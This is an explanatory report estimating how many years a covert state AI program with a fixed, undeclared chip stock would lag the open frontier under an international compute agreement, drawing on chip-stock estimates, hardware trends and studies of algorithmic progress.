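# How Far a Hidden AI Program Would Lag the Open Frontier as Algorithms Improve

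## What does it mean for a hidden AI program to lag behind?

A hidden AI program is a state's effort to develop advanced artificial intelligence while concealing the work from other states or from inspectors. Researchers who design international limits on AI worry that a developer working in secret could get ahead of those who obey the limits. But advanced AI takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and a hidden program would probably have far fewer of them than open developers do. It would then lag behind the open frontier, meaning the most capable systems that anyone develops openly or under declared, monitored conditions. How many years it would lag, and whether that gap would last, depends a good deal on improvements in algorithms, which every year let developers get the same capability from less computing power.

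No agreement of this kind exists yet, but several groups have described what one might look like. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest AI training runs and track the world's AI chips. They count covert state-backed projects among the ways the treaty could fail. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect violations to be covert, since a state that broke a ban would want to hide it, and they list progress in algorithms among the core difficulties for inspectors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a more recent catalogue of 28 ways to check compliance, has a separate group for covert projects.

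In this scenario, an agreement limits open development, and most of the world's AI chips are in declared data centers. One party has kept a small stock of undeclared chips and continues to train models on them.

### Chips, FLOP and training runs

Developers train a modern AI model by passing a huge quantity of text, images or other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and correcting those numbers slightly after each mistake. The model's training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), where one FLOP is a single operation such as an addition. For language models, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates training compute at about 6 FLOP per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained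 on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. This measure leaves out a chip's memory, which also matters for training, though Scher and colleagues judge that it matters less than arithmetic speed.

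A stock of chips determines the rate of computation, and training compute is that rate multiplied by the training time. Real training never keeps chips fully busy, so assume they run at 30 percent of their peak speed. Then 10,000 H100s would finish the 6 × 10^24 FLOP run in a little over three weeks, and 1,000 would need almost eight months. A compute cap, the legal limit central to most such proposals, can apply to either chips or training compute, and the draft treaty limits both. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and prohibit keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at 30 percent of peak speed, would take between six and seven years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

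Open developers work on a much larger scale. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 20 million H100s, counting all chips sold. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that a company with one million could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time.

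In practice no company uses its chips that way. In 2025 about half of OpenAI's compute went to inference, which means running finished models for users. The other half went to research and development. Most research compute goes to experiments, such as small runs that test an idea, the production of artificial training data, and models that are never released. Only a small share goes to the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. For Z.ai and MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies, they estimate 12.3 and 22.6 percent. These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP are probably somewhat higher because experiments leave chips idle more often.

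This matters for a hidden program because it might be able to skip experiments. Exploration would use most of its small stock of chips if it had to find everything out for itself, but it can put more of them into final runs if it can learn from open developers which ideas work. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern among their three companies. MiniMax fits it but Z.ai does not, so the question remains open.

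### Why more compute has produced more capable models

Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes, from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, and measured each one's loss, a number for how badly the model predicts the next token. The loss fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Where compute was the limiting factor and they spent it well, the curve was

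L(C) = (K / C)^0.050

with L the loss, C the training compute and K a constant. This is a power law, and its exponent is small. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and a hundred times the compute lowers it by about a fifth.

Each whole-numbered generation of GPT before GPT-5 used roughly a hundred times the training compute of the one before, as Epoch AI notes, and the generations differed greatly in what they could do. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes performance, measured by an objective metric such as loss, from capabilities, the real-world problems a model can solve. Performance rises continuously, while capabilities may appear abruptly and are harder to predict. No theorem guarantees that scaling laws will hold, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of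 deep learning, presents them as local empirical models whose slopes differ between settings. Developers have still bet on them, increasing the training compute of the most compute-intensive models about fivefold a year.

Under the power law, equal multiples of compute bring equal proportional reductions in loss, so the useful comparison between two developers is the ratio of their compute. The compute ratio is the open frontier's compute divided by the hidden program's. It is nine if the frontier has 9,000 chips and the hidden program has 1,000, and also nine if they have 900,000 and 100,000.

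### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

GPT-5 beats its predecessor GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. Bengio and colleagues use the pair to illustrate algorithmic progress, the usual term for improvements in algorithms, data and training methods that reduce the compute needed for a given capability. The term is a little misleading, since much of the gain may come from better data, as an Epoch AI essay points out.

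Suppose a training run of fixed length needs 9,000 chips and efficiency triples every year. After one year, a developer can get the same result with 3,000 chips, and after two years with 1,000. In general, if efficiency grows by a factor g each year, a capability that takes compute C today will take C / g^t after t years. The catch-up rate is the factor g by which the least compute anyone needs to match an already achieved capability falls each year.

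If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a developer who still owns all 9,000 chips can do after one year what would have taken 27,000 chips with the old methods, and after two years what would have taken 81,000. Researchers use the term "effective compute" for physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) builds this idea into the scaling law by letting a model's parameters and data count for more each year, at a steady exponential rate, and estimates the rate that best fits past models. Scher and colleagues adopt tripling for their treaty, though published estimates vary widely around that figure.

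For simplicity, the example assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. But some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that the proportion they save grows with the amount of compute. A scale-dependent improvement that reduces the compute needed by a factor of three at 9,000 chips may not save as much at 1,000.

Training gets cheaper through better hardware as well as better algorithms. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, partly because hardware improved. Pilz and colleagues distinguish hardware, which determines how many operations a dollar buys, from algorithms, which determine how much performance those operations yield. This distinction may not matter to an ordinary company, but it matters for a hidden program because cheaper chips help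 only if the program can obtain new ones unnoticed, whereas a better algorithm runs on the chips it already has.

### Three meanings of "behind"

Suppose an agreement takes effect at the start of 2030. At the start of 2031, open developers, working under monitoring, reach some capability, such as doing a month of a software engineer's work without help. The hidden program reaches the same capability at the start of 2034.

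A hidden AI program's lag is the time between the open frontier reaching a capability and the hidden program reaching the same capability. The frontier normally keeps advancing in the meantime. The lag can differ between capabilities, so it could be three years for one and five for another.

The time until the hidden program reaches the capability is four years, counting from the start of the agreement. This number doesn't depend on the frontier, and would be defined even if open developers had stopped in 2030 and never reached the capability. It is the number to watch for a government that fears one particular capability, such as help with designing biological weapons, because the danger begins when the hidden program reaches that capability, however far ahead other developers may be.

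The difference in capability at one moment is a separate quantity from the lag in time. At the start of 2031, it is how far the hidden program falls short of the open frontier, which can do the month-long task. This difference matters if the two sides ever come into conflict, for instance if open developers' systems have to defend networks against attacks by the hidden program's systems. Measuring it requires a scale of capability, and it does not convert into years at a fixed rate because progress is faster in some periods than in others. Epoch AI has measured both quantities for a different pair, models whose parameters anyone can download and the best closed models. In the first months of 2026, the downloadable models trailed by four months on average, and by 8 points on Epoch's index of capability, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the field had progressed half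 as fast, the same four-month lag would have meant a difference of about 4 points.

Falling compute requirements affect all three numbers, but not necessarily in the same way or direction. Pilz and colleagues describe two simultaneous effects. Through the access effect, more actors can afford a given level of performance over time. Through the performance effect, a given budget achieves higher performance, for the leader as well as the follower. A threefold yearly fall in compute requirements therefore does not by itself show that a program with few chips is catching up, though it may be. People often infer that it must be because they confuse the time needed to reach a fixed capability with the lag.

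### What the estimate needs

The compute ratio is one of four inputs to any estimate of the lag, and it should compare the compute each side uses for research. If an open developer has 100 times as many chips as the hidden program but uses half of them to serve users, while the hidden program serves nobody, the developer has only 50 times as much research compute. The covert penalty, the disadvantage of having to stay hidden, raises the ratio if concealment leaves some of the hidden program's chips idle or slow.

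After that, the ratio depends on how fast each side's compute grows. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. If the open side grew at that rate and the hidden program could add no chips, a ratio of 9 would become 36 after one year and 144 after two. If an agreement also froze the open side's chips, the ratio would stay at 9.

Another factor is the rate of algorithmic progress, which determines how quickly a fixed number of chips gains effective compute. An agreement may change this rate too, because developing new methods takes experiments that use compute, and some proposals would restrict the research directly.

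The last input is the diffusion delay, the time between an algorithm's use at the open frontier and its use by the hidden program. The delay may be close to zero for a published method and much longer for one that a company keeps secret. In the example with the 9,000 chips, a program with 1,000 chips could match the original run after two years if it got every improvement immediately, or after three years if each improvement took a year to reach it.

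## How much computing power could a hidden program have, and would it grow?

No one can know in advance how many chips a hidden program would have, but a few people who have designed AI agreements have guessed how many their own inspectors would miss. Their guesses range from 10,000 to about 3 million H100-equivalents, mostly because they assumed different totals for the world's stock of chips.

### How many chips might escape the count

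Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lead author of the draft treaty, guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, though he says nobody knows. He assumes that governments fear AI enough to accept intrusive inspections, and that inspectors trace the vast majority of existing chips and watch factories closely enough to account for nearly all new ones. On those assumptions, the hidden stock is largest on the day monitoring begins.

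The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a second estimate in July 2026 with its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI together. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them into data centers that both sides can audit. The group assumes that China starts cheating a year before the deal, and that both China's cheating and US enforcement are competent. It estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could hold back between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

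The group's median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, but one branch of the scenario gives the hidden program only about 500,000. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the group's interval of 0.1 to 1.4 percent is 200,000 to 2.8 million. Both figures fall within it, at 0.75 and 0.25 percent. The median does not account for the chance that someone discovers the program, and the 500,000 is an assumption about one fictional program. Astral Codex Ten has 98.5 percent of chips tracked and 1.5 percent possibly hidden. That would be 3 million H100-equivalents, slightly above the top of the group's range, so it is best read as a pessimistic case.

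Scher's numbers are much lower than the AI Futures Project's, but he gave no date for them. His range of 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents is 0.05 to 2.5 percent of the 20 million that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project's percentages, applied to the same 20 million, give 20,000 to 280,000, which is entirely inside his range. So the two may not disagree much about what share of chips inspectors would miss. If that share stays the same, delaying an agreement from the end of 2025 to the start of 2029 would make the initial hidden stock ten times larger in this scenario.

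These estimates are still judgments. The closest thing to a measurement comes from American export controls. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China despite those controls by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, is about 3.3 percent of the world stock, more than twice the top of the AI Futures Project's range. Export controls are much weaker than the agreements in question because they don't put inspectors inside China or require anyone there to declare the chips they own. A hidden program would therefore probably have less computing power than this, but the figure makes Scher's upper end of 500,000 hard to dismiss.

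Most chips, however, are in places that are easy to declare. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about Plan A, say that about 99 percent are in large, declarable data centers. The remaining 1 percent includes chips held by small legitimate owners, so it is not a measure of hidden chips. A state that hid chips would also have to give up a noticeable part of its own supply. According to Epoch AI's research collection *AI chips*, about 10 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China. To hold back 1.4 percent of the world's total, China would have to do without about a seventh of its own chips in the open economy.

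Public data are too imprecise to show whether 1 percent of AI chips were missing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the most detailed public count, relies on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and most of its uncertainty intervals span about a factor of two.

### What the chips could train

Running at 40 percent of their peak speed for 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, 100,000 H100-equivalents would deliver

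100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's AI company. A program with 100,000 H100-equivalents could do a run about 70 percent as large in a little over three months. It would reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours.

We can also compare hidden stocks with what open developers have owned. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's whole fleet was equivalent to about 103,000 H100s in 2023 and 386,000 in 2024. It also found that the largest single data center held 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025. By November 2026 the record was 1.5 million, at a site in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

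| Hidden stock (H100-equivalents) | FLOP in 100 days | Relative to Grok 4 | Time to match Grok 4's compute | Comparable open stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 0.07 | 4 years | One eighth of the largest data center in August 2024 |
| 100,000 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 0.7 | 145 days | All of OpenAI in 2023 |
| 500,000 | 1.7 × 10^27 | 3.5 | 29 days | Somewhat more than all of OpenAI in 2024 |
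| 1,500,000 | 5.2 × 10^27 | 10 | 10 days | The largest data center in November 2026 |

The bottom rows overstate how strong a hidden program would be. Grok 4 is only the largest training run that outsiders know about, and one more year of fivefold growth would raise the record to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, more than 500,000 chips could perform in 100 days. The calculation also assumes that every chip works on a single run for 100 days, which uses 27 percent of the year's compute. That is a larger share than Denain and Wu found at any of the three companies they studied, and it leaves less for experiments. If concealment kept half the chips idle, every figure in the second column would fall by half.

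One correction raises the estimate. The speed of 10^15 FLOP per second is for 16-bit numbers, and an H100 is about twice as fast on less precise 8-bit numbers, at 1,979 trillion operations per second according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI's understanding is that major developers now widely train with 8-bit formats. A hidden program that did the same could get up to about 7 × 10^26 operations from 100,000 chips. The compute ratio doesn't change if both sides use the same format.

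The ratio of open to hidden computing power depends on whom one counts as the open frontier. In the Plan A branch, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research and development, so the ratio is 200 for a hidden program with 500,000 and 67 for one with 1.5 million. These ratios compare the hidden program with all the world's declared research, which is the right comparison only if open developers share their results. OpenAI alone had about 850,000 H100-equivalents for research in 2025, so its ratio to a hidden program with 100,000 would have been 8.5.

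### Cheaper hardware helps only a program that can buy it

AI hardware improves fast enough that a few years' difference in the age of a chip matters a lot. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of all AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid, in constant dollars. Performance per dollar rose by about 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. It grew by only about 6 percent a year until the middle of 2024, then by roughly 100 percent a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. Since the early 2010s, it has grown by about 32 percent a year, doubling about every two and a half years.

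An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, so a billion dollars would have bought about 38,000 of them, leaving aside servers and buildings. The same amount spent on GB300s, a type of Blackwell chip, would have bought as much computing power as about 90,000 H100s. But a hidden program that already owned 38,000 H100s and could not buy anything would not benefit from newer chips.

Energy efficiency works in the same way. Leading chips do about 40 percent more computation per watt each year, according to Epoch AI, although its overview also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies 29 percent. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does roughly three times as much computation per watt as its A100, from 2020, a gain of about 32 percent a year. A hidden program that keeps its old chips needs the same electricity for the same work, while an open developer can replace its chips and train more with the power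 it has.

The price-performance figures end in 2025, so they don't reflect the later effects of the memory shortage. High-bandwidth memory is the most expensive part of an AI chip, and Epoch AI judges that it was perhaps the tightest limit on production by late 2025. By then, AI's demand for memory had also raised the prices of phones, cars and game consoles, which use memory from the same manufacturers. It is less clear how much the shortage has raised the price of AI chips. Epoch AI's series uses a single price for most chips for as long as they are sold, so it would not show a later increase. More expensive memory would slow the gains of anyone still buying chips, hidden or open, but would affect a program with a fixed stock only when it needed replacements.

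Both Scher and the AI Futures Project assume that a hidden program could get few or no new chips once an agreement was in force. If they are right, the estimate should exclude yearly gains in price-performance for the hidden program, but include them for the open frontier if the agreement lets declared data centers grow.

### How fast the chips wear out

A hidden program that cannot replace its chips will eventually have fewer of them, because chips burn out with time and use. Scher expects the number of unmonitored chips to fall for this reason and through continued inspections, but says he knows of no good estimate of how long this takes. Epoch AI says AI hardware generally lasts several years and calls the exact figures "a matter of controversy". It thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service.

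There is better data on how long developers use a chip design for their largest models. The median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with individual designs ranging from 2.3 to 4.5 years. Open developers drop a chip because a newer one does more per dollar and per watt, so these figures don't measure the chips' working life. A hidden program without newer chips would not have that reason to stop using its old ones.

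Without a measured failure rate, we can only calculate what different rates would imply. If 5 percent of the chips failed each year, 77 percent would still work after five years. At 10 percent a year, 59 percent would still work, and at 20 percent, about a third would. At about 13 percent a year, half would fail within five years, so a program that began with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have 50,000 after five years and 25,000 after ten.

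Losing chips to wear would be a real handicap over a decade, but it would build slowly. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year and the program received every improvement, its effective compute would still grow by a factor of about 2.6 a year, even after accounting for lost chips. Wear would have to destroy two thirds of the chips every year to cancel the efficiency gain.

### A fixed stock in a growing world

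The hidden program loses far more ground because open developers keep adding chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold. There are some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

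The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of the year were less than a year old. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will slow towards the same rate. The table projects the world's stock to 2028, along with that of a hidden program that starts with 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, buys nothing and loses 13 percent of its chips a year. It ignores wear in the rest of the world, which has little effect on a stock growing this fast.

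| End of year | Sold that year | World stock | Hidden stock | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 million | 20 million | 100,000 | 0.5% |
| 2026 | 33 million | 53 million | 87,000 | 0.16% |
| 2027 | 83 million | 137 million | 76,000 | 0.06% |
| 2028 | 208 million | 345 million | 66,000 | 0.02% |

In three years, the world's stock of chips rises from 200 times the hidden program's to more than 5,000 times. Most of that change comes from growth in the world's stock, which multiplies the ratio by 17. Wear on the hidden program's chips multiplies it by only 1.5.

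The projection may well be too high. The AI Futures Project forecasts 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, not 345 million, which implies growth of a little over twofold a year. One reason to expect a slowdown is that the industry's capital expenditure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks a faster build-out would require dramatic economic changes. With 200 million H100-equivalents in the world, the hidden program's share at the end of 2028 would be 0.03 percent, so the conclusion holds even if growth slows considerably.

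Counting in H100-equivalents may overstate what an old stock of chips can do. The measure covers only arithmetic speed, but newer chips also have better memory and better links between chips, which matter for running models. Epoch AI reports that world capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. A hidden program that relied on AI agents to do its research would fall behind faster than the table implies.

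This depends on whether the agreement lets open developers keep adding chips. If it stopped chip production everywhere, the world stock would stay at 20 million, and the hidden program's share would fall only as its chips wore out faster than declared ones. For this reason, the AI Futures Project has the declared side keep adding chips in its scenario. Its researchers would rather have open developers advance through more compute than through better algorithms, because they argue that algorithms can spread to a hidden program and chips mostly can't.

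The result also depends heavily on the assumption that inspectors catch nearly all new chips. Suppose that 0.1 percent of each year's production were diverted to the hidden program. At the growth rates in the table, it would gain 33,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, 83,000 in 2027 and 208,000 in 2028. Ignoring wear, its original 100,000 would grow to about 424,000. Its share of the world's chips would still fall from 0.5 to 0.12 percent, but a government worried about one particular dangerous capability would face a program with four times the compute it started with.

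## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

A hidden program that cannot add chips can still advance if better algorithms let it do more with the ones it has. Researchers mostly agree that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold a year, but their estimates of the rate vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year. Compute requirements would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years at the lowest rate and in less than 14 months at the highest.

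The low and high estimates measure different things. The threefold rate comes from language models published between 2012 and 2023 and covers only pre-training, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. The 60-fold rate comes from 2023 to 2025 and describes how quickly developers matched test scores that someone else had already reached. The 60-fold rate is more relevant to a hidden program following an open frontier, because such a program would mostly be matching what others had done, but the evidence for it is weaker. About 10-fold a year is probably the best single guess for recent catch-up, and neither threefold nor 20-fold would be surprising.

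### Two ways to measure the rate

Estimating algorithmic progress from existing models requires each model's release date, its training compute and some measure of its capability. All such estimates rest on limited data, because developers often keep training compute secret and most tests stop being useful after a few years, when every new model scores near the top.

One method is to fit an equation relating compute, date and performance to the data, which gives an estimate of the rate of progress. It uses every model, including those that set no records, but the estimate can be far off if the equation is wrong.

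Alternatively, the researcher can pick a capability level and list the first model that reached it, along with each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The catch-up rate is the slope of the best straight line through these models on a graph of compute against date, with compute on a logarithmic scale. If the first model took 10^25 FLOP and the one using the least compute two years later took 10^23, the rate is 10-fold a year. This method needs few assumptions, but a typical line is fitted to only two to eight models, so one odd model can change the slope a lot.

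### Language models from 2012 to 2023

The early estimates were for image recognition. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that matching AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute than it had in 2012, so the compute needed fell by less than half each year on average. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) fitted a statistical model to many classifiers and found that compute requirements halved about every nine months.

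Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language models in 2024. They collected more than 400 models from about 200 papers and their own tests, and had enough information to use 231. Each had a score for how well it predicted the next token in WikiText or Penn Treebank, collections of text that researchers have used for many years. In simplified form, their equation was

L = A / (N e^(at))^α + B / (D e^(bt))^β

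where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of tokens of training data and t the time in years. The constants A, B, α and β describe how the loss falls as developers add parameters and data. The rates a and b describe how much more each parameter and each token counts for as algorithms improve. Since training compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate a + b.

They tried about 90 versions of the equation and chose one that did well at predicting models they had left out of the fit. In that version, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. That is a reduction of a little under threefold a year, with an interval of roughly twofold to fivefold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives almost the same range, twofold to sixfold, and also cites a 2024 study.

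These figures leave out post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering. Post-training has improved a great deal since 2023. According to a review by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by roughly as much as if they had been trained with 10 times the compute. So the overall rate in recent years was probably higher than threefold, even if the 2024 estimate was right about pre-training.

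### Estimates since 2023

Newer models have outgrown the older tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by putting 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then supposed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

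C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains from more compute while keeping the same recipe of algorithms and data, and b is the quality of the recipe. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which includes several sizes trained with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of e^1.77, or about sixfold, a year.

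This answer is very sensitive to k, which they had only 12 Llama models to estimate from. The first two generations imply fivefold and fourfold falls, while Llama 3.1 implies a 20-fold fall, and the confidence intervals together range from no progress to 50-fold. Estimating k from all the models at once gave about threefold, while a simple regression on compute and date gave 20-fold, with an interval of 7 to 40. They also drew lines at ten capability levels, where the compute needed fell between twofold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10, but they trusted these results less and put them in an appendix.

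Aaron Scher thinks the lines deserve more weight, partly because they are based on more models than the 12 used to estimate k. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average over ten tests. He drew a line for every fifth point on the index, and the median line fell 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the levels with better data was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60. Other reasonable choices of data mostly gave between 10-fold and 100-fold.

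As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the training compute, and did better on tests. That is equivalent to the compute needed falling about 40-fold a year. But this is only one pair, which Scher picked partly because both models were close to the most efficient of their time. Overall, he expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, well below his headline figure, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

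In the February 2026 review, Anson Ho, who led both the 2024 and the 2025 studies, gave his best guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls around 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. His estimate counts all training compute, including post-training, and he said he might give different numbers on another day.

| Estimate | Models covered | Method | Fall per year | Range |
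|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023, pre-training only | Equation | 3-fold | 2 to 5 (95% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2023–2025 | Equation | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (across Llama generations) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2023–2025 | Lines | 10-fold (median) | 2 to 400 (across levels) |
| Scher in MIRI, 2025 | 2023–2025 | Lines | 16-fold (median), 57-fold (weighted mean) | 2 to 30,000 (across levels) |
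| Scher's overall expectation | Following year | Judgement | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80% interval) |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | Recent years | Judgement | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |

Ho himself finds a 10-fold fall each year a little hard to believe. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3's recipe would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. He suspects that better training data and scale-dependent improvements account for much of the difference.

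### Catching up and going first

Scher's lines measure catch-up, not progress at the frontier. Frontier progress is how much the best systems would improve each year through better algorithms alone, if developers' compute stayed the same.

Catch-up is easier to measure than frontier progress because it happens in public. Measuring frontier progress properly requires knowing how well an old method would perform with today's compute. Hardly anyone runs old methods at that scale, so researchers extrapolate from smaller models. In the *Rosetta Stone* data, algorithms alone would have raised frontier capability by about 0.3 units a year, compared with a total rise of 0.55. If that is right, the frontier would have advanced a little over half as fast with compute held fixed.

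There are good reasons to expect catch-up to be faster. A follower knows that the goal is possible, and often roughly how the leader reached it, and may be able to train on text that the leader's model wrote. The leader may also have used far more compute than necessary, especially if it had plenty of chips and wanted to be first. Part of the apparent progress is then only the follower avoiding that waste. But if returns to extra compute diminish quickly at the frontier, matching the gain from a good algorithm there could take an enormous amount of compute, so Scher does not assume that catch-up is always faster.

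The catch-up rate is the right one for a hidden program as long as it is behind an active open frontier, because everything it is trying to do has been done before. But that rate was measured on a sample of companies, and a program with less access than they had to methods, data and other people's models would have a lower rate.

The frontier rate applies if a hidden program seeks a capability that nobody has reached, which could happen if open developers had stopped or the program had overtaken them. The historical rate is probably too optimistic for this case, because that progress came from the whole field, with many thousands of researchers and a rapidly growing supply of compute for experiments. A small program with fixed chips would have to find the improvements by itself.

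### Do companies with better algorithms use less compute?

The equation in the 2024 study assumes that all companies have equally good algorithms at a given date. Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that some companies have better algorithms than others, and that companies decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are.

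Suppose a company with weak algorithms compensates with a huge dataset and ends up with a model no better than a rival's. A researcher who cannot observe the quality of the algorithms will conclude from this pair that data does not help much. Because datasets have grown as models have improved, the researcher will then attribute too much of the improvement to algorithms. If the companies with the best algorithms also have the largest datasets, data will look more useful than it is, and the researcher will underestimate algorithmic progress.

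Whitfill does not know whether dataset size and algorithmic quality are more often positively or negatively correlated. In his simulations, with true progress of 45 percent a year, a correlation of −0.5 produced an estimate of 93 percent, and a correlation of +0.5 produced 16.5 percent. The size of these errors depends on how much he assumed companies differ.

He also offers some evidence that the real bias is upwards. In experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, the exponent β, which describes how much additional data helps, is about 0.37, while the 2024 study found about 0.04. The estimated continuous rate of progress has β in its denominator, so it could be nine times too high. If that error applied to the whole estimate, compute requirements would be falling by only about 12 percent a year.

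Twelve percent a year seems much too low. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass, and the two exponents could differ for other reasons. The 2024 study attributes the gap to the sizes of the models in its dataset. The 2025 study avoids much of the problem by estimating k from models that share a recipe, and still gets sixfold. Some individual cases would also make no sense at 12 percent a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and Anson Ho calculates that this implies progress of twofold to fivefold a year. Whitfill's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust the narrow interval around the threefold estimate, but not to believe that progress has been negligible. Ho has since used updated data to widen that interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

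### Slopes that depend on where you draw them

Lines avoid Whitfill's equation, but small choices change their results enormously. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* contains an early example. The compute needed for image classifiers with 60 percent accuracy halved every 7.7 months. For 80 percent it halved every 6.7 months, and for 88 percent every 0.67 months, which would mean it fell by a factor of about 250,000 a year.

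Trend lines fitted to language models give equally strange results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. This happened only because one company used compute more efficiently than the other, but a line through the two models would show the compute needed falling 244-million-fold a year. Scher's line for an index score of 45 falls 30,000-fold a year, while his line for a score of 50 falls only twofold.

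One objection to Scher's result was that it depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher reran the analysis without these two models, the weighted average dropped from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, so they do not explain the high rates. The median is the better number to use because a line like the one for 45 hardly affects it.

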